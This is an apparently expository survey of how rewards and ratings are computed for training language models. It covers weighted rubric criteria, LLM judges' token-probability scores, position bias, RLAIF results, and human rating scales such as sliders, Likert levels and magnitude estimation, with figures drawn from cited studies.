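### Hand-set weights in rubrics

More recently, developers have often attached constants to the criteria in a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one by importance. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a mistake to avoid. The reward is the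 total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assigns fixed weights to "hard" and "soft" criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion of recommending a safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the right dose, shows the correct formula and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other four criteria, scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. Yet under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that lacks an essential criterion is "invalid". A weighted sum can't express that unless the essential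 weight is larger than all the others combined.

Some rubrics give faults negative weights, and the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding them. With one desirable item weighted 3 and one fault weighted −1, an empty answer scores 0.25 because it avoids the fault. The extra credit is usually harmless, since the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change which ones it favors.

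Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge weigh the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric and giving the answer one score from 1 to 10. This produced the strongest results overall. They warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". The importance labels didn't seem to help either. On 1,000 medical prompts, a model trained with the labels scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for one trained without them.

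*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions with the same criteria throughout, and only the method of turning verdicts into a reward changed. Coverage measures how many detailed, case-specific criteria the answers meet. Appropriateness uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model scored both, and the figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

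| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, weights adjusted by hand | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Judge's overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |

To adjust the weights, the researchers tripled those of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to 0, and penalized needless tests. This didn't help, probably because an answer can still make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting three easy ones, if the other weights are equal. In a test on answers from the untrained model, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group prevents this trade-off within that group.

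The judge's overall score works better than the weighted sum here, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's. The advantage also varies by subject. In science, where criteria often require deriving a result rather than just mentioning it, overall scoring recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness.

An overall score also weights the criteria, but nobody can inspect the weights. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that judging the criteria together dilutes each one. If a criterion accounts for a tenth of the judge's overall impression, even a large difference on it changes the verdict only slightly, and noise can easily hide that change. Judging each criterion separately avoids this, but the developer then has to decide how to combine the verdicts.

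A judge can also set the weights without giving the overall score. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compares weights that a judge wrote for each task with one hand-set list for all tasks. On three models, the hand-set list matched or improved safety, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and changed usefulness by at most a point. *RUBAS* kept the hand-set list because it was simpler and easier to reproduce. Together with the medical results, this suggests that adding up separate verdicts is a bigger problem than setting the weights by hand.

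A criterion's influence depends on both its weight and whether the sampled answers differ on it. If every answer meets the criterion, its weight can't help distinguish them. *MatrixReward* (2026) argues that hand-set weights may not match a criterion's current usefulness for learning, and cites POW3R, a method that shifts weight towards criteria on which the sampled answers differ.

A criterion's influence also depends on how far apart the judge scores answers that meet it and answers that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of the first group minus that of the second. The criterion's effect on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. A criterion with a weight of 1.0 and a gain of 0.4 has an effect of 0.40, which is less than the 0.56 of a criterion with a weight of 0.7 and a gain of 0.8.

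Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With raw scores from one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This happens partly because a small gain often means the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion, and dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in its scores.

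## How is a score computed from a model's token probabilities?

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An LLM judge that writes "4" has therefore usually given some probability to "3" and "5" as well. The software often picks the most likely token and discards the probabilities. In that case, a judge that gave "4" a probability of 45% and a judge that gave it 99% produce the same text. A token-probability score uses these probabilities, so it can take any value in a range even if the judge has only five levels to choose from.

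### Comparing two answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human raters. For one task, their prompt contained instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The next token should then be "1" or "2". They read the log-probabilities of these two tokens, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and applied a softmax:

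$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

The softmax rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.48, "2" has 0.32 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the score for Summary 1 is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32), or 0.6. The formula also equals σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), the Bradley–Terry formula with a difference in log-probabilities in place of the reward gap.

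The order of the summaries affects the result. Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models as judges and showed them each pair in both orders. The largest model favored the same position both times on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21%, and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model mostly favored the first summary, while the other two mostly favored the second. To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues averaged each summary's probability over the two orders.

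Suppose a judge slightly prefers summary A to summary B, with log-odds of 0.5 (a probability of 62%), but coming first adds 2 to any summary's log-odds. A's probability is then 92% when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. The judge's written choice is A in the first order and B in the second, which is a tie, but A still wins on average probability, with 55%. The average always favors the summary the judge prefers if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds each time. However, it understates the preference, at 55% instead of 62%. Averaging the log-odds would give 62%.

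Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much it helps to average a judge model's probabilities over both orders of the responses before choosing a verdict. They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and gave half a point for a tie. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 56.7% when they took its most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, averaging first only raised accuracy from 88.1% to 88.4%.

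### What RLAIF achieved

Lee and colleagues had the largest PaLM 2 model score pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the resulting probabilities, and used that reward model to train the smallest PaLM 2 model. They trained another copy of the smallest model with a reward model based on human choices (RLHF). People then compared the two trained models' responses with each other and with the starting model's.

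| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on both tasks. On a third task, people judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. The length adjustment matters because both kinds of training made summaries longer, and people may favor longer summaries.

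These results support using a language model as the rater, but they don't show that its probabilities are better than its written choices. Lee and colleagues chose probabilities because they are easy to obtain and carry more information, and did not train a model on written choices for comparison. Their measure of agreement with people also discards the extra information, because 0.6 and 0.99 count as the same choice. On summaries, the largest rater agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest.

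### Rating one answer

For a rating, the judge reads one answer and the prompt asks for a level. The score is the expected value, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \cdot P(k)$$

*G-Eval* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to score summaries and dialogue because judges had written the same digit too often, which left many texts tied.

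Consider two answers on a five-level scale, where the judge assigns the following probabilities:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The most likely level, called the mode of the distribution, is 4 for both answers, so the judge would write "4" each time. The expected value, or mean, is 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.75 + 1.80 + 1.00 = 3.73 for A and 0.10 + 0.45 + 1.80 + 1.75 = 4.10 for B.

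The mean assumes an interval scale, so renumbering the levels can change which answer has the higher mean, as it can with averaged ratings. In this example, B has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, because B is at least as likely as A to score at or above each level.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested a method that avoids this assumption. It takes the probability that a score drawn at random from one answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's, and subtracts the probability that it is lower. Renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change the result. In the example, B's score is higher with a probability of 0.45, lower with 0.23 and tied with 0.31, so B's advantage is 0.22.

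Lee and colleagues used expected scores directly as rewards. They prompted the smallest PaLM 2 model for a score from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 meant "awful" and 10 meant "perfect". They then rescaled the expected score to run from −1 to 1. With a linear rescaling, a score of 7.3 becomes (7.3 − 5.5)/4.5, or 0.4. This method needs no reward model, because the PaLM 2 model scores each new response during training.

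People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. When the smallest model instead compared pairs of summaries to train a reward model, the figure was 68%, or 59% after the adjustment. When the two methods' summaries were compared directly, people chose those from direct scoring 60% of the time. These results don't isolate the effect of using ratings instead of comparisons, because a separate reward model can also become less accurate as the trained model's responses become less like the reward model's training data.

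Direct scoring also worked on helpful dialogue, with a win rate of 66% over the starting model. In this experiment, the judge was the starting model itself, so the model improved by training on its own scores.

### The mean against the likeliest level

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean with the mode for four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging. The judges rated responses one at a time, rated both responses in one prompt, or chose between them, with and without written reasoning. The tests used RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human judgements. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

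The table shows accuracy (%) when two of the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning. The "cautious mean" is the mean minus a penalty for the probability on levels below it, so it favors answers that are less likely to be bad. For answers A and B above, the cautious means are 3.01 and 3.46.

| Judge and benchmark | Mode | Mean rounded to a level | Mean | Cautious mean |
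|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 81.4 |

Rounding the mean to a whole level removes most of its advantage, which suggests that the mean helps mainly by separating answers that would otherwise tie. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely level (the mode) was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties adds about 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, of the total gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points of 7.1. On pairs that didn't tie, the mode was about as accurate as the mean, so a developer who uses modes and discards ties would lose data but little accuracy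 on the remaining pairs.

The mean can also do worse than the mode. When Prometheus-2-7B chose between MT-Bench responses without reasoning, its accuracy was 43.0% with the mode and 33.4% with the mean, both worse than guessing. The mode probably did better because contradictory verdicts in the two response orders often produced ties, which earn half a point. The mean replaced those ties with definite choices, mostly wrong ones. Using probabilities to break ties helps only if the judge's small preferences are right more than half the time.

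*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared expected scores with the most likely ratings and chose expected scores for a new preference dataset. The judge, the open model Qwen3-235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The final score was the average of the four expected values.

| Measure | Expected scores | Likeliest levels |
|---|---|---|
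| RewardBench 2, overall | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| RewardBench 2, ties subset | 0.833 | 0.729 |
| AlpacaEval, agreement with people | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| AlpacaEval, Spearman correlation | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The ties subset tests how sensitive a judge is to similar answers. Scores rose more on this subset than on the benchmark as a whole, as expected if fractional scores mainly help with close cases. RewardBench 2 averages six subsets equally, so the ties subset accounts for a bit more than a third of the overall gain of 0.046. On AlpacaEval, agreement with people rose, but the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, fell slightly. Melikidze and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons.

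Melikidze and colleagues also compared expected scores with scores that the judge wrote out, on 60,829 pairs of responses. The expected scores put the preferred response ahead in 76.7% of pairs, with no ties. The written scores did so in 75.4%, with 14.7% ties. They interpret this as favoring expected scores, but that depends on whether the 75.4% is a share of all pairs or only of untied pairs. The description implies all pairs. In that case, the written scores put the wrong response ahead in only 9.9% of pairs, compared with 23.3% for the expected scores, and would lead by 82.7% to 76.7% if each tie counted as half a point. If the 75.4% leaves out ties, the expected scores lead by 76.7% to 71.6%, again counting each tie as half a point. The RewardBench 2 results are therefore better evidence for expected scores.

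An expected score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the softmax favors the most likely token. The means of 3.73 and 4.10 in the earlier example assume a temperature of 1, the value that Wang, Zhang and Choi used. At 0.5, the means would be 3.88 and 4.27. As the temperature approaches 0, both means approach 4, the mode. Developers who compare expected scores with a set threshold should therefore keep the temperature fixed. A separate question, calibration, is whether any temperature makes the probabilities match how often people prefer an answer.

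### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. This tends to concentrate the probability on one score. For example, if the judge has just written that an answer is good but incomplete, one score may be much more likely to follow than the others. The probabilities then mostly reflect how well each score fits that explanation, even though a different explanation might have led to another score.

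Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this effect by comparing the average standard deviation of the judges' scores with and without a short explanation. For GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench, it was 0.82 levels on the nine-level scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. When Melikidze and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3-235B, the model put all the measured probability on a single level for every aspect of both responses in 88.4% of prompts, and in those cases the expected score is the level the judge would have written.

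This removes much of the mean's advantage. Leaving out the explanation raised the four judges' average accuracy for separate ratings on RewardBench by 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the mode. With the mean, the gain ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-4o to 10.6 for Prometheus-2-7B. Qwen3-235B's win rate with expected scores was also higher without reasoning (76.7% against 73.5%), although this comparison has the same problem with ties. Leaving out the reasoning made scoring about 15 times as fast.

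Reasoning is more useful when a weaker judge has to choose between two answers. Using the mean, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench choices was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Lee and colleagues also had judges choose between summaries. With a basic prompt, explanations raised the judges' agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. In 59% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model trained on labels made with both explanations and detailed instructions to summaries from one trained on labels made with the basic prompt alone.

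The results are fairly consistent if an explanation helps a weak judge compare the answers but also removes information about how close the decision was. The help may matter more for choices, and the lost information for ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only one reasoning prompt per setting and asked for short explanations, so their results may not apply to recent models that reason at length.

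Sampling several explanations and averaging the probabilities that follow them can recover the lost spread. Lee and colleagues tried this with 16 explanations per order, but agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. It fell further as they raised the temperature, and they suggest that sampling produced worse explanations than always taking the most likely token. If so, averaging captures more of the variation between explanations but also includes more bad reasoning.

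In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers had a model choose which of two responses better followed a written principle, and used the probabilities of the two options as training targets. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, the probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.40 and 0.60. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.60, 0.02 becomes 0.40, and 0.55 stays the same. They report that this led to better and more robust behavior.

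Clamping keeps the judge's choice but removes most of the information about how strong that preference was. If nearly all the probabilities are extreme, nearly all the targets become 0.40 or 0.60. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.60 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a target of 0.99. Clamping mainly prevents the reward model from learning very large gaps from an overconfident judge, but it doesn't recover the uncertainty the judge had before it wrote its reasoning.

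### Numbers that aren't one token, and tokens that aren't numbers

The formula for expected scores assumes that each level is a single token, but some models split 10 into "1" and "0". On a scale from 1 to 10, the lowest and highest scores then start with the same token. If the judge is certain to output 10, it puts all its first-token probability on "1", and a formula that uses only the first token returns a score of 1. The probability of a 10 is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability that "0" comes next. A scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

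A judge model may put most of its probability on tokens that aren't scores. Suppose it gives 0.97 to "I", as the start of a sentence, 0.02 to "4" and 0.01 to "5". Rescaling the two score probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33, for an expected score of 4.33. This looks like any other score, but it is computed from only 3% of the probability.

When the open models judged without reasoning, Wang, Zhang and Choi reduced this risk by starting the models' replies with words such as "Rating A:". When a reply had no fixed format, they used the last position where score tokens had more than half the probability. If they found no valid token, they gave the response a 1, or recorded a tie if the judge was making a choice. A 1 is the score for a terrible answer, so a good response could lose a comparison because of how the judge formatted its reply.

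When Melikidze and colleagues had Qwen3-235B reason and write out its scores, their software failed to read 20,181 of about 486,000 replies, or 4%. It had no failures when they used expected scores without reasoning. This doesn't show that every score was meaningful, because the formula returns a number whenever the probabilities of the levels are available. A better check is to record how much probability the valid tokens had before rescaling.

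Software may also return only some of the probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues received the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In the 88.4% of prompts where one level had all the measured probability, the other four levels weren't among those 20, so their true probabilities were small but not exactly 0. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.90, for example, no missing token could have had a probability above 0.005.

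Rating two answers in one prompt is also difficult because the judge writes the first score before the second, so the second may depend on the first. To get the full distribution on a nine-level scale, a developer would have to insert each possible first score and read the probabilities for the second. Wang, Zhang and Choi considered this too expensive for models they could reach only through a paid interface. They used only the most likely first score, so their results for this format leave out the uncertainty in that score.

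If an interface hides all token probabilities, a developer can ask for the score many times and average the replies. G-Eval did this with GPT-4, which didn't provide token probabilities, and sampled 20 replies for each text. The average is only an estimate. For answers A and B above, with true means of 3.73 and 4.10, the standard errors with 20 samples are about 0.21 and 0.19, so the estimated means would be in the wrong order roughly one time in eleven. With 100 samples each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

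## Do people rate more consistently on continuous or discrete scales?

A model's token probabilities can show that a 3 and a 4 were about equally likely. People don't give probabilities with their ratings, but a developer can offer them a slider instead of a list of levels, so they can mark a point in between.

A slider may keep small distinctions that a short list of levels would discard, or it may mostly record noise, because a rater who marks an output 63 today might mark the same output 71 tomorrow.

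The error from a coarse scale also depends on how much raters disagree, because averaging can undo the rounding only when their opinions vary. *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems* (Medo and Wakeling, 2010) gives the example of an item with a true quality of 3.4 on a five-level scale. If all the raters judge it perfectly, they all round to 3, and their average is wrong by 0.4 however many raters there are. If their opinions are instead spread evenly between 2.9 and 3.9, about 60% choose 3 and 40% choose 4, and the average is 3.4.

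In their simulations, extra levels made little difference to accuracy when the ratings were simply averaged, but could help much more when an algorithm gave greater weight to the most accurate raters. However, the simulated raters always had an exact opinion to round, and experiments are needed to test whether people do too.

### Seven described levels against a slider

*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) reports six experiments on short texts, some written by people and some by computer programs. Groups of 22 university staff rated weather forecasts, and groups of eight linguistics students rated descriptions of pictured objects, such as "the small blue fan". Some groups chose from seven numbered levels, each with a description. Others moved a pointer along an unmarked line labeled only at its ends, and the software converted the pointer's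 position to a score from 0 to 100. Two groups later repeated their experiment.

The table gives Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the texts in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Texts and attribute | Seven levels | Seven levels, repeated | Slider | Slider, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object descriptions, adequacy | 0.598 | – | 0.471 | 0.595 |
| Object descriptions, fluency | 0.640 | – | 0.676 | 0.729 |
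| Forecasts, clarity | 0.497 | 0.453 | 0.485 | – |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.533 | 0.488 | 0.480 | – |

In the first runs, raters agreed with each other more on the seven-level scale than on the slider in three of the four comparisons. The largest gap was 0.127, for adequacy. But when the same students repeated the slider experiment, their agreement on adequacy rose by almost as much (0.124), so differences of this size can arise without any change of scale. Belz and Kow summarize the results for object descriptions as favoring the slider, but this is true only for fluency.

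The correlations between each rater's scores from the two runs were 0.67 and 0.59 for the slider and 0.66 and 0.70 for the seven levels. The small apparent advantage for the levels may come from the texts, because the slider group rated object descriptions both times and the seven-level group rated forecasts.

The two formats were nearly interchangeable for comparing systems. The systems' average scores correlated at about 0.95 between formats. Of 166 possible differences between pairs of systems, 73 were statistically significant with the slider and 69 with the levels. Scores from both formats also predicted about equally well how often other people could pick out the right object from its description.

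Belz and Kow recommend sliders partly because their raters strongly preferred them. On a discrete scale, a rater whose opinion falls between two levels has to choose one that doesn't match it, while a slider lets them mark a point in between. Belz and Kow also argue that researchers regard slider scores as better suited to standard statistical methods. This is a weaker reason, since slider scores can be just as ordinal as scores from numbered levels.

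### Ratings from 0 to 100 in machine translation

In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read machine translations and rate how far they agreed that each text was fluent, using either five levels or a slider from 0 to 100. Each task had 100 sentences, including some exact repeats and deliberately damaged copies with two words duplicated in the wrong places.

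To compare the formats, Graham and colleagues divided the slider scores into five bands and calculated unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement. If the bands are equally wide, scores of 59 and 61 count as a disagreement, while 41 and 59 count as an agreement.

| Scores | Same worker, repeated sentence | Two workers, same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels, all workers | 0.505 | 0.160 |
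| Five levels, reliable workers | 0.517 | 0.084 |
| Slider, all workers | 0.496 | 0.119 |
| Slider, reliable workers | 0.647 | 0.128 |
| Slider, all workers, standardized | – | 0.127 |
| Slider, reliable workers, standardized | – | 0.169 |

Without filtering, the slider was slightly less consistent than the five levels. The large gain in workers' consistency with their own earlier scores, from 0.496 to 0.647, came from removing unreliable workers. Graham and colleagues kept a worker only if a statistical test showed that the worker's scores differed more between an original sentence and its damaged copy than between two showings of the same sentence. 13.1% of workers passed this test.

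Part of this gain follows from the filter itself, because it selects workers whose repeated scores are close together, which is what the kappa in the first column measures. Filtering also changed the mix of languages, since about 60% of the French and Spanish judgements met the standard, but only 10% of the English and none of the German did.

*Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*, a follow-up by the same team, collected about 91,000 slider ratings. It kept workers who reliably scored damaged sentences lower than the originals, and did not use repeated sentences to choose them. Just under half the workers passed. With scores split into two bands at 50, the kappa for repeated sentences was 0.68, compared with 0.70 before filtering and 0.80 after filtering in the first study. The two studies used different data, but the comparison suggests that much of the first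 study's improvement depended on using the repeats to choose workers.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

Some raters are generous and others are strict, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Standardizing removes these habits. If a rater's scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, each score *x* becomes

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Suppose one rater gives three translations 40, 50 and 60, and another gives them 50, 70 and 90. Standardizing each rater's scores by that rater's own mean and standard deviation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

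After standardizing the slider scores, Graham and colleagues put the lowest fifth in one band, the next fifth in another, and so on. Agreement between reliable workers rose from 0.128 to 0.169, only slightly above the 0.160 for the five-level ratings, which they had neither filtered nor standardized. The standardization formula also works on ratings from 1 to 5, although Graham and colleagues say that standardized scores can't be used with discrete levels. In both cases it assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality. Without standardized five-level ratings to compare, we can't tell how much of the gain requires a slider.

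They give another reason for caution about standardized agreement. With two bands instead of five, standardizing raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.51 even for unfiltered workers, higher than the 0.48 for reliable workers.

Standardizing assumes that every rater saw answers of similar quality. If one rater happens to get mostly bad answers, subtracting that rater's mean makes those answers look average. This is less likely when each rater scores 100 sentences than when each scores only a handful.

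The raw slider scores help explain why the choice of format had so little effect on agreement. When the same worker scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 14 points on average, and when two workers scored it, they differed by 29. Five equally spaced levels are 25 points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a score by about 6 points on average. With seven levels, rounding would move it by about 4. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the raters rather than from rounding, and a finer scale can't remove it.

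The slider spread the translation systems' average scores further apart. In one comparison of 11 systems, the averages ran from 1.90 to 2.00 on the five-level scale, about 2.5% of the available range, and from 44.6 to 69.6 on the slider, about 25% of the range. The same two systems ranked worst on both scales, but the best system differed. With about 80 ratings per system, some of the differences in order are probably due to chance. In a later article, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report that their method substantially improved the ability to detect significant differences between systems. This benefit is separate from agreement on individual sentences.

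### Scoring against a reference answer

In magnitude estimation, raters can use any number, as long as their scores are proportional to quality. If a reference answer is worth 100, an answer twice as good gets 200 and an answer half as good gets 50. Researchers usually take logarithms of these scores so that doubling always counts as the same distance.

Novikova and colleagues built on this method in 2018 with RankME, in which raters also compare several outputs side by side. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that the organizers of the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition between text generators, used RankME partly because it had made ratings significantly more consistent. The challenge's raters saw five systems' outputs for the same input and could give ties.

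RankME, which some researchers cite as evidence for continuous scales, differs from ordinary ratings on a list of levels in at least three ways: raters can give any number, they have a reference with a fixed score, and they compare several outputs at once. The last two could raise agreement on their own. In earlier experiments, Belz and Kow (2010) found that evaluators agreed more when they compared two texts than when they rated them.

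Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four ways of judging replies to 50 Reddit conversations. Three language models wrote the replies, and a group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers used each method to judge their readability and coherence. One group rated the replies on a six-level scale, and another ranked them from best to worst. The other two groups used magnitude estimation, scoring each reply from 0 to 999 relative to a human reply. The human reply always had a score of 100 in one of these groups, and in the other its score was calculated separately for each conversation using a formula.

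The table shows the consistency version of the intraclass correlation (ICC), with absolute agreement in brackets.

| Design | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six levels | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.77) |
| Magnitude estimation, reference always 100 | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.92 (0.92) |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference scores | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.81 (0.81) |
| Ranking | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.80) |

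Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales produce more consistent ratings. The raters in the third row could also give any number, but they were slightly less consistent on coherence than raters with six levels, which casts doubt on this conclusion. Even that result may overstate their consistency. If the reference is assigned 40 in one conversation and 90 in another, raters who stay close to the assigned number will seem to agree that replies in the second conversation are better.

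The figures in brackets also need careful interpretation. Everyone who ranks three replies assigns the same three ranks, so no rater can be more generous than another, and absolute agreement automatically equals consistency. Removing each rater's average during normalization would have a similar effect on the magnitude estimates, but the six-level ratings had no such adjustment.

These coefficients appear to describe the average of all 40 workers, not a single worker. The relationship between the two is

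$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ that of the average of *k* raters. An $R_{40}$ of 0.75 corresponds to an $R_1$ of only 0.07, and the formula then predicts 0.53 for 15 raters and 0.65 for 25. When Santhanam and Shaikh split the six-level group into 15 slower and 25 faster workers, the values for readability were 0.58 and 0.61, both well below 0.75, as this reading would lead one to expect.

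This matters for preference datasets, which usually have only a few raters per answer. By the same formula, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.18 with six levels and 0.59 with magnitude estimation and a fixed reference. The second design would be far better for such a dataset, whatever caused the difference.

Raters can be highly consistent without measuring what they were asked to measure. Readability and coherence scores correlated at 0.1 on the six-level scale, but at almost 0.8 with either kind of magnitude estimation. Raters using magnitude estimation may have compared each reply as a whole with the reference and given similar numbers for both attributes.

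*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) then tested the effect of the reference directly. All 77 workers used magnitude estimation, but only some saw a reference reply with a score of 100. The table gives the ICC for each group, which had 18 to 22 workers.

| Questions on screen | Reference | Readability | Coherence |
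|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | No | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both together | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One at a time | No | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One at a time | Yes | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference raised consistency in three of the four comparisons, although the response format stayed the same. It also raised the average score, from 59 to 73 when both questions were on screen. Santhanam and colleagues suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number seen. But a pull toward 100 doesn't by itself help raters agree on which replies are better. The reference also gives raters a common unit and an example to compare with, and either could help them agree. Since raters saw the reply and its number together, the experiment can't separate these effects.

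The results of such small experiments are also unstable. The two groups without a reference had ICCs for coherence of 0.76 and 0.15, although the only planned difference between them was whether the questions appeared together. None of these experiments gave raters a reference with a discrete scale, which would test whether a reference also helps on a discrete scale.

### How people use a scale with 101 values

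Many sliders aren't truly continuous because they record only whole numbers. Roitero's (2020) thesis, *Cheap IR Evaluation*, examines whether this matters. It describes an experiment in which crowdworkers scored documents from 0 to 100 for relevance to a search topic. They rated 4,269 documents in groups of eight, with ten workers per document.

Workers rarely used most of the 101 values. Scores of 0 and 100 made up 41% of the total, and all multiples of ten, including those two, made up 60%. Of the scores from 1 to 99, 32% were multiples of ten, compared with the 9% expected if workers had used every whole number equally often.

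Roitero then looked for cases in which a worker might have wanted a value between two whole numbers. If a worker has already given a 7 and an 8 and now gives another 7 or 8, the ideal score may have been 7.5. This happened in fewer than 5% of the scores where it was possible, mostly with scores between 0 and 10 for barely relevant documents. The 5% figure is an upper limit, because some workers surely meant to repeat the score.

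The ends of the scale were a bigger constraint. A worker who has given a 0 can't go lower for an even less relevant document, and adding decimals wouldn't change that. In 31% of the scores that could have been affected, the worker repeated an end value already used in the same group. Roitero compared these cases with the documents' average scores and with magnitude estimates from an earlier experiment, and estimated that the worker needed a more extreme value in 9% to 15% of scores.

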